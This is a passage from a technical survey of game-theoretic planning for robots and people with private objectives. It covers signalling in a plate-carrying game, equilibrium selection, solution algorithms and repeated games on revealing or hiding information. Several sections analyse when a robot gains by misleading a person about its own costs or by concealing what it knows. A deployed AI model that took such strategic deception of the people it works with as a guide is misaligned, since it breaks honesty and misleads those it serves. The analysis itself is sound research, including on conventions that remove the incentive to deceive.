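| Robot's model of the person | Prior | Robot's plates, by step | Person's plates, by step | Person's average estimate of θ_R | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
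|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully informed** | none | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| **Teachable** | none | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Rational** | uniform | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 4/7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Trusting** | uniform | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Rational** | low | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
| **Trusting** | low | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

With the trusting model, the robot brings one plate even though it was willing to bring two. The person concludes that the robot dislikes carrying and brings two plates in the second step. The robot gains 0.4 compared with doing all the work, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short.

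Under the low prior, the trusting person still takes over and ends with 2, while the rational person is not misled by the single plate, so the robot does all the carrying and the person gets 4. Under the uniform prior, being rational makes no difference to what happens.

### Where the cutoffs come from

The two average estimates under the uniform prior follow from what each person thinks a single plate means.

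A robot with nothing to gain from influencing the person brings one plate when $\theta_R$ is between 1/3 and 1, because one plate is worth more to it than two or none. A trusting person who sees one plate therefore infers that $\theta_R$ is in this range. Under a uniform prior, the average value of $\theta_R$ over the range is its midpoint, 2/3.

A robot that expects the person to take over makes a different comparison. If it brings one plate and the person then brings two, the table gets three plates and the robot pays for one, which leaves it with $3 - \theta_R$. If it brings two plates, the person leaves it to bring two more, and it ends with $4 - 8\theta_R$. One plate is better when

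$$3 - \theta_R > 4 - 8\theta_R, \quad \text{that is, when } \theta_R > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

The upper cutoff is still 1. A robot that brings nothing in the first step also gets the person to take over, and ends with 2, so it does better by bringing a single plate as long as $3 - \theta_R$ is more than 2. A rational person works this out and infers from a single plate that $\theta_R$ is between 1/7 and 1, with an average of 4/7.

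Robots with $\theta_R$ between 1/7 and 1/3, including the one in the example, are the imitators. Under the uniform prior, they make up 2/9 of the robots that bring a single plate. A rational person knows this proportion but can't tell which robots they are. Since 4/7 is still well above 1/3, the person takes over, and a robot with $\theta_R = 0.2$ benefits from the many robots that really do dislike carrying. A rational person's beliefs are right on average but can still be wrong about this particular robot.

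### When most robots are willing to carry

The second prior is a Boltzmann distribution with parameter 0.1. If its density is proportional to $\exp(-\theta_R/0.1)$, about 96% of robots have a $\theta_R$ below 1/3. The average $\theta_R$ above 1/3 is 0.43, which matches the trusting person's estimate in the table. The average between 1/7 and 1 is 0.24, close to the table's 0.22. The 0.22 therefore seems to be what a rational person would conclude if the robot brought one plate, rather than the two it actually brings.

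Losey and Sadigh argue that a single plate can't convince this rational person that $\theta_R$ is above 1/3, so the robot has to do the carrying. Their reasoning amounts to a rule that, in the second step, the person takes over if their estimate of $\theta_R$ is above 1/3 and otherwise leaves the work to the robot. They don't check whether this rule is consistent with how robots would behave in response to it. The following calculation checks this for the low prior.

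| Person's response to a single plate | Robots that then bring one | Their average θ_R | Response required by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 1/7 to 1 | 0.24 | Leave the work to the robot |
| Leaves the work to the robot | 1/3 to 1 | 0.43 | Take over |

In equilibrium, the person can neither always ignore single plates nor always respond to them. If the person ignores them, only robots that really dislike carrying bring single plates, so a single plate is reliable evidence of that dislike and the person should respond. If the person responds, robots whose dislike is as low as 1/7 also bring single plates to imitate those robots. About 85% of single plates then come from imitators, so the person should ignore them again. Under the uniform prior this problem doesn't arise, because the average dislike among robots that bring single plates stays above 1/3 even with the imitators included.

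The second row of the table also assumes that a robot gains nothing by bringing no plates. If the person ignores a single plate but takes over when the robot brings none, a robot gets 2 by bringing none and $4 - 8\theta_R$ by doing all the work. Every robot with $\theta_R$ above 1/4 then brings none, and no robot brings exactly one plate any more. The average $\theta_R$ among the robots that bring none is 0.35, just high enough for the person to take over under the rule.

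Bayes' rule no longer determines the person's belief after a single plate. Only robots with $\theta_R$ between 1/7 and 1 could gain by bringing one, and their average $\theta_R$ under this prior is 0.24, so the person can reasonably ignore the single plate. A robot with $\theta_R = 0.2$ then brings two plates in each step, as in the paper. The published outcome can therefore be part of an equilibrium, but only if no robot brings a single plate in that equilibrium. If players don't randomise, no cutoff between bringing two plates and bringing one is consistent with Bayes' rule.

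### The choice of equilibrium

The rule is a choice among equilibria. In the last step, if the person expects the robot to bring nothing, the person's best response is to bring two plates, and the robot's best response to that is to bring nothing, whatever its type. If the person instead expects the robot to carry on, the person should stay out of the way as long as there is any chance that the robot will carry, because the penalty for carrying at the same time is prohibitive. Unless the person is certain that $\theta_R$ is above 1, both ways of dividing the work are equilibria of the last step, and the person's estimate of $\theta_R$ doesn't determine which one is played.

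Losey and Sadigh also have the person wait in the first step. The average $\theta_R$ under the uniform prior is 0.75, so if the person applied the same rule then, they would do the carrying instead.

The table shows three perfect Bayesian equilibria of the full game. In all three, the person waits in the first step. They differ in when the person takes over in the second step.

| Person takes over if the robot brought | Robots bringing two first | Robots bringing one first | Robots bringing none first | Rewards when θ_R = 0.2 (robot, person) |
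|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plate or none | below 1/7 | 1/7 to 1 | above 1 | 2.8, 2 |
| None | below 1/4 | no robots | above 1/4 | 2.4, 4 |
| Any number | below 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | above 1 | 3.2, 3 |

All three exist under both the uniform prior and the low one, so the prior alone can't determine whether a robot will mislead a rational person. The paper's contrast between the two priors depends on the additional assumption that the players use the person's estimate to decide who carries.

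In the last row, the players take turns. The person brings two plates in the second step whatever the robot did, so the robot can't gain by pretending and brings as many as it would have brought anyway. With $\theta_R = 0.2$, both players do better than when the robot misleads the person. A fixed convention about who does what can therefore remove the incentive to deceive, without either player learning more about the other's objective.

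Losey and Sadigh avoid this question by assuming that both players coordinate on the same equilibrium. When both parameters are below 1/3, they choose the equilibrium in which the robot carries, a choice they describe as conservative. The choice also affects how much the robot seems to gain from influence. Misleading the person leaves the robot 0.4 better off than doing all the work, but 0.4 worse off than taking turns.

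Planners that compute equilibria separately can fail to coordinate even if they use the same method. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows this in a simulated chase. The pursuer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, the evader finds one in which it turns left, and each keeps mispredicting the other. Learning from repeated play doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues ran four learning algorithms on small signalling games. All four reliably reached an equilibrium when there was only one and every type had a single best signal. With several pooling equilibria, three of the four succeeded only partly or only from some starting points. When the only equilibrium was semi-separating and required randomising, three failed and the fourth succeeded only sometimes.

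A robot can instead treat the equilibrium as hidden and infer it. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulate people and a robot crossing an open space, with everyone's goals known. With two players there are two equilibria, one for each order of passing. With three players there are eight. In two, everyone curves around the middle in the same direction, and the other six are the orders in which three players can pass.

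The robot in this study starts a game solver from 50 random sets of strategies to find as many equilibria as it can. It gives more weight to those that better predict the observed movements, and plays its part in the most probable one. Averaging the equilibria wouldn't work because the average of passing on the left and passing on the right is usually something nobody would do. In 100 simulated encounters, all three players did better on their own objectives with this robot than with one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. The simulated people had already agreed on an equilibrium, so the robot had a single one to identify.

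In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) assume that social norms and personality determine which equilibrium a person aims for. They estimate that equilibrium while a person and a robot pick up and place objects close to each other. With a simulated person who was defensive, selfish or norm-following, their robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. In a study with real participants, it performed similarly to two people working side by side.

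An unknown equilibrium also makes objectives harder to infer. When the two cars at the crossing choose simultaneously, an ordinary western driver who thinks the southern car has priority eases off, just as a cautious one does. If half of western drivers are cautious, and an ordinary one is equally likely to think either car has priority, seeing the western driver ease off raises the southern driver's probability that he is cautious from 1/2 to only 2/3.

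## How are these games solved in practice?

A planner with no other player can work backwards from the last step, because the value of a state depends only on the states that can follow it. When objectives are private, the planner has to treat the state and belief as one *augmented state* $(x,b)$. Beliefs vary continuously, and even a coarse grid over them is large. In steps of 0.01, a belief over two types of driver has 101 possible values, and a belief over four types has 176,851. If each driver has four types and is unsure of the other's type, there are about 31 billion pairs of beliefs for every position of the cars.

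A planner must also choose an action for every type. With four actions and ten types, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible assignments at a single augmented state. Evaluating an assignment requires the belief that each action will produce, and in equilibrium that belief depends on the assignment itself.

Practical methods avoid part of this work by making assumptions about the players or by accepting a solution that is only close to an equilibrium.

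### Solving for every possible belief

In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos keep the equilibrium exact but restrict the form of the strategies. Each player's action depends only on its current type and on the common belief $b$. The algorithm starts at the last step and, for every possible $b$, looks for strategies $\sigma$ that satisfy

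$$\sigma_i(\cdot \mid \theta_i) \in \arg\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\,\sigma_j,\,b}\Big[\, r_i + V_{i,t+1}\big(F(b,\sigma,u),\,\theta_i\big) \Big]$$

for both players and all their types. Here $F$ is Bayes' rule, and $V_{i,t+1}$ is what player $i$ can expect from the next step onwards.

Player $i$ may choose any strategy $\rho$, but the other player updates their beliefs using $\sigma$, the strategy they expect player $i$ to follow. If a driver secretly departs from $\sigma$, the other driver sees different actions but still interprets them using $\sigma$. The solver therefore has to find a $\sigma$ that is itself the best choice of $\rho$ when beliefs are updated using $\sigma$, which is harder than an ordinary maximisation.

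The algorithm stores a solution for every belief at every step. A forward pass then starts from the prior, repeatedly looking up the strategies for the current belief and updating that belief after each action. The computation grows only linearly with the number of steps. No player can gain by switching to a strategy that uses the whole history.

In the paper's example, two players decide in each of two rounds whether to contribute to something that benefits both. As in the plate game, each would rather the other did the work. Both players get 1 in any round in which at least one of them contributes. Contributing subtracts either 0.2 or 1.2 from a player's payoff, depending on the player's type, and each player has a 0.1 probability of being the type that loses 1.2.

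In the last round, a high-cost player never contributes. A low-cost player gets 0.8 by contributing, and otherwise gets 1 if the other player contributes. If each player believes the other has the high cost with probability below 0.2, the equation has three solutions. In the first, only player 1 contributes, and only if its cost is low. In the second, only player 2 contributes, and only if its own cost is low. In the third, each player contributes at random if its cost is low. The algorithm needs one solution for each belief before it can move back to the first round, and Vasal and colleagues choose the third.

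With that choice, the first round has an equilibrium in which player 2 contributes only if its cost is low and player 1 never contributes. A low-cost player 2 gets 0.8 in each round, or 1.6 in total. If it didn't contribute in the first round, player 1 would mistake it for a high-cost player and contribute in the second round if its own cost was low. Player 2 would then get nothing in the first round and 0.9 in the second. Swapping the players' roles gives a second equilibrium, and in a third, low-cost players contribute with probability 0.74 in the first round. The method can produce every structured equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect one over another.

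For games with no last step, *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2016) replaces the backward pass with a single equation for strategies and values together. Repeated updating reliably solves a discounted Markov decision process, but the usual proof doesn't apply here because the equation is not a maximisation. Vasal and colleagues nevertheless solved a version of the contribution game with no last step numerically, on a grid of beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.95, a low-cost player got between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two such players could each average 0.9 with perfect coordination, and at most 0.81 if each contributed at random.

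A structured equilibrium may not exist, even though every finite game of this kind has some perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The belief can jump when a type stops using an action, which breaks the continuity that standard existence proofs need. Vasal and colleagues give conditions for existence and, where those fail, suggest checking separately each combination of types taking an action never, always or sometimes. Two players with two types and two actions each give 81 combinations, and with four types each they give 6,561.

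Ouyang and colleagues also work backwards over common beliefs, in a model that is closer to traffic. It includes a public state, which could hold the cars' positions, and lets players receive noisy signals about each other's private information. Their proof that equilibria of this kind exist covers only a subclass of these games.

### Searching a game tree

A planner can also list every possible course of play as a tree and improve the strategies repeatedly. Konicki and colleagues adapt *counterfactual regret minimisation* to do this. At each decision point, the method records each action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the current strategy, and moves probability towards the actions with the most regret.

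The standard method gives little weight to situations that the current strategies rarely reach, so it can leave empty threats in place. Konicki and colleagues instead assume that play has reached each decision point and calculate regret from the player's belief there. After each round of strategy changes, they recompute the beliefs, using Bayes' rule where it applies and elsewhere spreading the probability evenly over the most plausible histories.

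The method provably converges for two-player zero-sum games. It was also tested on about 2,000 general-sum games derived from a card game with hidden chance events. After 500 repetitions, the most a player could gain by changing its action at any one decision point averaged about 0.01, in games with payoffs of around 10. Ten times as many repetitions reduced this gain by 30% in the smaller version of the game and 15% in the larger one, whereas the proven bound for zero-sum games would shrink by a factor of about three. The strategies are therefore close to an equilibrium, but it is not clear that more computation would eliminate the remaining gain.

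Running times were of the same order as for the standard method. The size of the tree is a more serious limit for robots. If two cars can each choose among five accelerations at each of 50 steps, the tree has about $10^{70}$ endings. (Zero-sum games with one informed player are easier, because a linear programme can compute their value.)

### Fixing how the person learns

In their block-tower study, Sagheb and colleagues decide in advance how the person will interpret each of the robot's actions. Only the robot has a private type, and both players receive the same reward. The method, *Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination*, finds a Bayesian Nash equilibrium at each augmented state and carries its value back to earlier steps. With a common reward it reduces to

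$$V(x,b) = r(x) + \max_{u_H,\,u_{R,1},\dots,u_{R,N}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} b(\theta_i)\, V\big(F(x,b,u_H,u_{R,i})\big),$$

where $u_{R,i}$ is the action of the $i$-th type of robot and $F$ now gives both the next state and the person's next belief. The best joint plan is an equilibrium because any change that helped one player would help both.

The next belief depends on the action the person sees, but not on what the other types of robot would have done. For each human action, the planner can therefore find the best action for each robot type separately. With ten types and four actions for each player, it compares 160 values instead of about 4 million.

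However, the answer depends on the learning rule. In one of the study's examples, a person and a robot share control of a position on a line, with a block worth 1 at position 0 and a block worth 2 at position 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. The person can move the position by 0.2 in either direction and the robot by 0.1, but a "confused" robot can only move left. The person assigns a probability of 0.2 to the robot being able to move both ways. The computed policy sends both types of robot left, for a reward of 1.

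This person learns slowly. A single move to the right proves that the robot is capable, but in a run from position 1, a simulated person watched a capable robot turn right and still ended with a belief of only 0.4 that it was capable. If the person used Bayes' rule, the pair could do better from position 0.6. In the first step, the person and a capable robot would move right, while a confused robot would move left. If the robot was capable, they would just have time to reach the far block. If not, they would be at position 0.7 and could still get back to the near one. The expected reward is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$.

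A fixed learning rule also doesn't account for changes in the robot's strategy. The planner could insert its newly computed policy into the person's learning rule and solve the game again, but repeating this may never converge. In the plate game with mostly willing robots, the person would keep switching between taking over after a single plate and ignoring that plate.

Sagheb and colleagues demonstrated the method with two types of robot, on the line and on a simulated arm that could reach for three goals.

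### When only the person has a secret

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning reverses the roles, since only the person knows the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to rewrite this game as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each decision specifies a robot action and a human action for every possible value of $\theta$, so the number of possible decisions grows exponentially with the number of values.

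Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove these assignments. In their example, a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step the person and the robot can each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The robot considers *conditional plans*, such as preparing meat now, and then a second slice of bread if the person prepares bread or another batch of tomatoes if the person prepares tomatoes. Let $q$ be a plan that starts with $u_R$ and continues with the plan $v(u_H)$ after the person does $u_H$. Its value when the person wants recipe $\theta$ is

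$$W_q(x,\theta) = r(x;\theta) + \gamma \max_{u_H} \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u_H,u_R)\; W_{v(u_H)}(x',\theta).$$

A human who knows both the recipe and the robot's plan can work out the value of each of her actions, so the planner needs to keep only her best action. The robot then chooses the plan with the highest average value under its belief about $\theta$. With ten recipes, the number of choices at each step would fall from about 4 million to four, and the solution would still be optimal.

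Malik and colleagues report that this made exact solvers faster by several orders of magnitude. It also lets the solvers drop the assumption that people are perfectly rational, by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by Boltzmann probabilities or any other rule based on the actions' values. Long interactions are still difficult to solve, because with four actions per player there are about 4 trillion three-step conditional plans before any pruning.

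The shortcut wouldn't work in the plate game because the person doesn't know $\theta_R$. She needs a belief about the robot to evaluate her own actions, so the planner would have to track that belief too.

### Treating the person as part of the environment

If the modeller fixes a rule $u_H = g(x,b)$ for the person's actions, as well as a rule for how the person learns, only the robot has decisions left to make. The game becomes a Markov decision process on the augmented state:

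$$V(x,b) = \max_{u_R} \Big[ r_R\big(x,u_R,g(x,b);\theta_R\big) + \gamma\, V(x',b') \Big],$$

where $x'$ and $b'$ are the state and the person's belief after the robot's action. The trusting person in the plate game follows such a rule, so the robot there only has to compare what it would get from each possible first action.

A robot that doesn't know what the person wants faces a partially observable problem. Malik and colleagues describe a simplified version of the cooking task in which the person considers only her recipe and what is already prepared. The robot can then treat her as part of the environment. It can't do this if she also considers what the robot will learn from her, because her behaviour then depends on the robot's plan.

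The resulting policy is a best response to a model of a person, but it is not necessarily part of any equilibrium. A person who becomes familiar with the robot's behavior may learn to exploit it, like the challengers that beat Littman's fixed soccer policies.

### Estimating and replanning

In the basic version of Soltanian and Zhang's method, a car estimates the other car's parameter, solves the game as if the estimate were correct, takes the first action and then updates the estimate. It repeats this at every step. Their method does not use grids of beliefs.

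The game solver builds on linear-quadratic games, in which each player's equilibrium policy is a linear function of the state. A computer can find these policies by working backwards through a set of matrix equations. The game of pushing a cart is a one-step case, where two linear equations gave both forces. Turning a car or avoiding a collision is neither linear nor quadratic, so the solver uses *iterative linear-quadratic* approximation:

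1. Guess a policy for each player and simulate the trajectory they produce.
2. Near that trajectory, replace the dynamics with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game and update the policies.
4. Repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

The result is a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change to its own strategy. The method is fast because it examines only the neighbourhood of one trajectory. A full grid with 50 positions and 50 speeds for each of the two cars would have 6.25 million cells, even without beliefs.

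Updating the estimate requires the derivative of the other car's policy with respect to its parameter. Soltanian and Zhang hold the final trajectory fixed and differentiate only the last linear-quadratic solution, which is less accurate but takes much less computation. They also limit the signalling term to one step ahead, because predicting what the other car will learn over the whole horizon would mean solving a game at every predicted step.

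A planner that relies on an estimate in this way treats it as certain for the whole horizon, so it assigns no value to learning more. Suppose the southern car assigns probability 0.6 to the western driver being cautious, and predicts that an ordinary driver would drive on. It could also wait for a second to see which type he is, which would reduce its reward by 0.5.

| Southern car's plan | Reward if he is cautious | Reward if he is ordinary | Expected reward |
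|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive on** | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| **Ease off** | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| **Hold back, then decide** | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A planner that assumes the most probable type uses only the column for a cautious driver, so it drives on, which has the lowest expected reward of the three plans. A planner that averages over both types rejects driving on, but it can find the best plan only if its plans can include a later decision.

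### Plans that branch

A *contingency game* allows such plans. The robot's actions have to be the same for every type of driver until a chosen branching time, after which there is a separate continuation for each type. If $u_0$ is the shared opening and $u_\theta$ the continuation for type $\theta$, the robot's side of the problem is

$$\max_{u_0} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \max_{u_\theta} R_R(u_0,u_\theta;\theta),$$

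and the solver also has to find a plan for each type of the other driver.

The conditional plans in the cooking task branch after every action. Branching only once makes the problem much smaller, since two types need only one opening and two continuations. A plan that branched on two possible observations at each of 50 steps would have about $10^{15}$ continuations.

The method assumes that the other driver's type will be clear at the branching time, whatever the robot does before then. It therefore counts the benefit of keeping the robot's options open, but not the benefit of actions that would reveal the type sooner. The assumption can also overstate the value of waiting. If the southern car holds back and learns nothing, its best remaining choice is to ease off, for an expected 3.9. Holding back is better than easing off immediately only if the chance of learning the type is above 5/6.

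### Linear-quadratic games with private information

Linear-quadratic games are comparatively easy to solve when both players see the state, so researchers have tried to extend them to private information. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies one spacecraft pursuing another. Both spacecraft know the cost functions, but each has only its own noisy measurements, which the other can disrupt.

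One method for solving pursuit-evasion games starts with an evader that does nothing and computes the pursuer's best response, which requires an estimate of the state. The evader's best response then requires an estimate of both the state and the pursuer's estimate. Each further response adds another level of estimates for the players to track. In simulations, however, the value of the game settled after a few rounds, which suggests that the deeper levels add little.

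*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026), by the same researchers, stops the regress by assuming that each player takes the other's estimate of the state to be the same as its own. The algorithm alternates between two passes. One computes how the players should estimate the state given their strategies, and the other computes strategies given these estimates. In a pursuit with a four-dimensional state, the cost was within 1% of the cost with unlimited levels of belief when both players had equally good sensors. When one had far better sensors, the gap was 4% or 8%, and the strategies could differ substantially from those with unlimited levels. The passes converged in these examples, but there is no proof that they always do.

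Neither method covers private objectives. Guan and colleagues explain that a player who doesn't know the other's cost parameters would need a probability and a separate hierarchy of beliefs for each possible value. They call this "a separate and substantial research problem in its own right", and add that no general closed-form solution exists even for a single player.

Some private objectives should be easier to handle than others. If $\theta$ is a target, as in the lunar-lander example, a cost of $(x-\theta)^2$ is jointly quadratic in $x$ and $\theta$, so $\theta$ can serve as an extra state variable. If $\theta$ is a weight, such as a driver's aggressiveness, a cost of $\theta x^2$ is not jointly quadratic. Vasal and colleagues point to later work showing that, under certain conditions, linear-quadratic games with private types have a structured equilibrium whose strategies are linear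 in those types.

| Method | Main assumption | Equilibrium guarantee | Demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured equilibria** (Vasal and colleagues) | Independent types and public actions | Exact perfect Bayesian equilibrium, if the equations have a solution | Two players with two types and two actions each, over two rounds or without end |
| **Regret minimisation with beliefs** (Konicki and colleagues) | A finite game tree with two players | Convergence proved only for zero-sum games | About 2,000 general-sum games |
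| **Recursion on state and belief** (Sagheb and colleagues) | Common reward and a fixed learning rule | Best joint plan under that learning rule | Two types of robot, on a line and with a simulated arm |
| **Modified update for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** (Malik and colleagues) | Common reward, known fully to the person | Optimal pair of policies if the person is rational | Cooking with three ingredients |
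| **Person as part of the environment** (Losey and Sadigh's trusting person) | A fixed rule for the person's responses | None, only a best response to the rule | Two-step plate game |
| **Estimate and replan** (Soltanian and Zhang) | The current estimate is correct | Local Nash equilibrium of the estimated game | 300 simulated crossings of two cars, with 50 steps each |
| **Contingency game** | The type becomes clear at a set time | Equilibrium of the branching game, often only local | Two types in the crossing example |
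| **Linear-quadratic game with limited beliefs** (Guan and colleagues) | Known costs, private measurements and linear strategies | Approximate, with no proof of convergence | Pursuit with a four-dimensional state |

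## When does it pay to reveal an objective, and when to hide it?

A player who acts on private information usually reveals some of it. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe the resulting choice between exploiting the information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a longer-term advantage. This choice is easiest to analyse when the players' interests are opposed, because anything the uninformed player learns can only hurt the informed one.

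### Repeated games with one informed player

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a player should reveal in a zero-sum game with many rounds. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates their model with pairs of payoff matrices, $G^a$ and $G^b$. Chance picks $G^a$ with probability $p$ and $G^b$ otherwise, and only player 1 learns which. The same matrix applies in every round. Player 1 chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and player 1 wins the number where they meet from player 2. Both players see the row and column, but player 2 doesn't see the payoffs, which could reveal the matrix.

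The table shows what player 1 can earn per round in the long run if $p$ is 1/2.

| Game | $G^a$ | $G^b$ | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe to reveal** | $\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Better to hide** | $\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
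| **Better to hint** | $\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{bmatrix}$ | $\begin{bmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{bmatrix}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the safe-to-reveal game, player 2's column makes no difference, so player 1 can play the winning row. In the better-to-hide game, player 1 could play the top row under $G^a$ and the bottom row under $G^b$, but player 2 would know the matrix after one round and could hold player 1 to 0 from then on. Player 1 does better by ignoring its knowledge of the matrix and choosing each row half the time.

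In the better-to-hint game, player 1 gets 0 whether it reveals everything or nothing. If player 2 knows that the matrix is $G^a$, it can hold player 1 to 0 by playing the middle column, and if it knows that the matrix is $G^b$, it can do the same with the left column. If player 2 knows nothing and player 1 also acts as if uninformed, player 2 can play the right column, where player 1's payoff averages 0.

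Suppose instead that player 1 picks a row at random at the start and keeps to it. Under $G^a$ it picks the top row with probability 3/4, and under $G^b$ with probability 1/4. If player 2 sees the top row, its belief in $G^a$ rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The left column then gives player 1 an average of $\tfrac34 \times 4 = 3$, the middle column $\tfrac14 \times 4 = 1$, and the right column $\tfrac34 \times 2 - \tfrac14 \times 2 = 1$. If player 2 sees the bottom row, its belief falls to 1/4 and the calculation is the same with the matrices swapped. Either way player 1 averages at least 1, because player 2 now knows too much to play the right column safely but is not certain enough to rely on one of the others.

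### The general result

Let $u(p)$ be the most that player 1 can guarantee per round without using its information. This is the value of the average matrix $pG^a + (1-p)G^b$. In the better-to-hint game, $u$ is 0 at the beliefs $p = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and rises linearly to peaks of 1 at $p = 1/4$ and $p = 3/4$.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$, the smallest concave function that is at least $u$ everywhere. A concave function cannot dip, so here $\operatorname{cav} u$ equals 1 everywhere between the two peaks of $u$. At $p = 1/2$, where $u$ dips, player 1 gains 1 by hinting. At $p = 3/4$, $\operatorname{cav} u$ equals $u$, so player 1 should reveal nothing more.

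Player 1 can reach any point on such a line by *splitting* the belief. Suppose that it wants player 2 to hold belief $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, and that these beliefs average to $p$. It then sends signal $s$ under matrix $k$ with probability

$$x(s \mid k) = \frac{\lambda_s\, p_s(k)}{p(k)}.$$

With $\lambda_s = 1/2$, $p_s(a) = 3/4$ and $p(a) = 1/2$, this gives the 3/4 used above. A choice of row is enough to send the signal without words.

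Player 1 can't do better in the long run because a Bayesian observer's belief can't keep moving forever. Before each round, the average of player 2's possible next beliefs equals the current one. Renault derives from this that, with an even prior, the change in belief averages at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ per round over $n$ rounds, counting the changes in both probabilities. Over 100 rounds that is at most 0.1. When the belief hardly moves, player 1 must be acting almost identically under both matrices, so it can earn little more than $u$. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, states the result for a game of $n$ rounds with value $V_n$ per round:

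$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) \;\le\; V_n(p) \;\le\; \operatorname{cav} u(p) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$.

The gap matters in short games. A single round of the better-to-hint game is worth 2, because player 1 averages 2 against every column by playing the top row under $G^a$ and the bottom row under $G^b$, and player 2 has no later round to use what it learns. In the better-to-hide game, player 1 can conceal the matrix until the last round and then exploit its knowledge of it. Over ten rounds, player 1 earns 1/4 in each of the first nine and 1/2 in the last, an average of 0.275 per round.

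To calculate these beliefs, player 2 needs to know player 1's strategy, which a person facing an unfamiliar robot is unlikely to know. Tomala's proof gives player 2 a defence that doesn't require this knowledge. Player 2 calculates what the average payoff so far would have been under each matrix and compares it with a target, which is 1 for both matrices in the better-to-hint game at even odds. It then plays as if each matrix had a probability proportional to the amount by which its average exceeds the target. If the averages are 1.3 under $G^a$ and 1.1 under $G^b$, it plays as if $G^a$ had probability 3/4. In the long run, this keeps either average from staying above 1, whatever player 1 does.

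*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends part of the theorem beyond average payoffs. The most player 1 can guarantee is still $\operatorname{cav} u$ for any payoff that no finite number of rounds can affect. But if the hidden matrix can change during play, a hint given at the start goes out of date. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) describes a strategy for this case in which player 1 reveals nothing at some beliefs and splits the belief at others, though the paper only conjectures the general pattern.

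When both players have private information, the infinitely repeated game may have no value, because the most player 1 can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest payoff player 2 can hold it to. As Tomala recounts, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that the values of the discounted games still converge as the players become more patient.

### Hiding a destination

In a matrix game, a signal can be as simple as a choice of row. A vehicle's movements also take it somewhere, so acting as if it had no particular destination can leave it badly placed. Hexner analysed this problem in *A differential game of incomplete information* (1979). Two players move continuously for a fixed time $T$, and each wants to finish closer to a target than the other. Only player 1 knows where the target is. If the target $\theta$ is equally likely to be at $-1$ or $1$ on a line, a simple version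 of player 1's expected cost is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \big(R_1 u_1^2 - R_2 u_2^2\big)\,dt + \big(x_1(T)-\theta\big)^2 - \big(x_2(T)-\theta\big)^2\right],$$

where $x_i$ is player $i$'s position, $u_i$ its velocity, and $R_i$ the cost of its effort. Player 1 minimises $J$ and player 2 maximises it.

In equilibrium, player 1 steers for the midpoint, as if it didn't know the target either, until a critical time $t_r$. It then turns towards the true target, and player 2 follows at once. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, give the critical time as

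$$t_r = \arg\min_t \int_0^t \big(d_1(s) - d_2(s)\big)\,ds.$$

Here $d_i$ is the rate at which player $i$ loses by steering toward the midpoint instead of the target. Concealment hurts both players, and player 1 should continue it as long as doing so improves its total position relative to player 2.

In the version above, $d_i(t) = R_i/(R_i + T - t)^2$. Suppose $T = 1$, $R_1 = 1/4$ and $R_2 = 1$, so player 1 is penalized less for the same movement.

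| Player 1 reveals the target | Player 1's loss from steering for the midpoint | Player 2's loss | Player 1's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **At time 0.5** | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| **Never** | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

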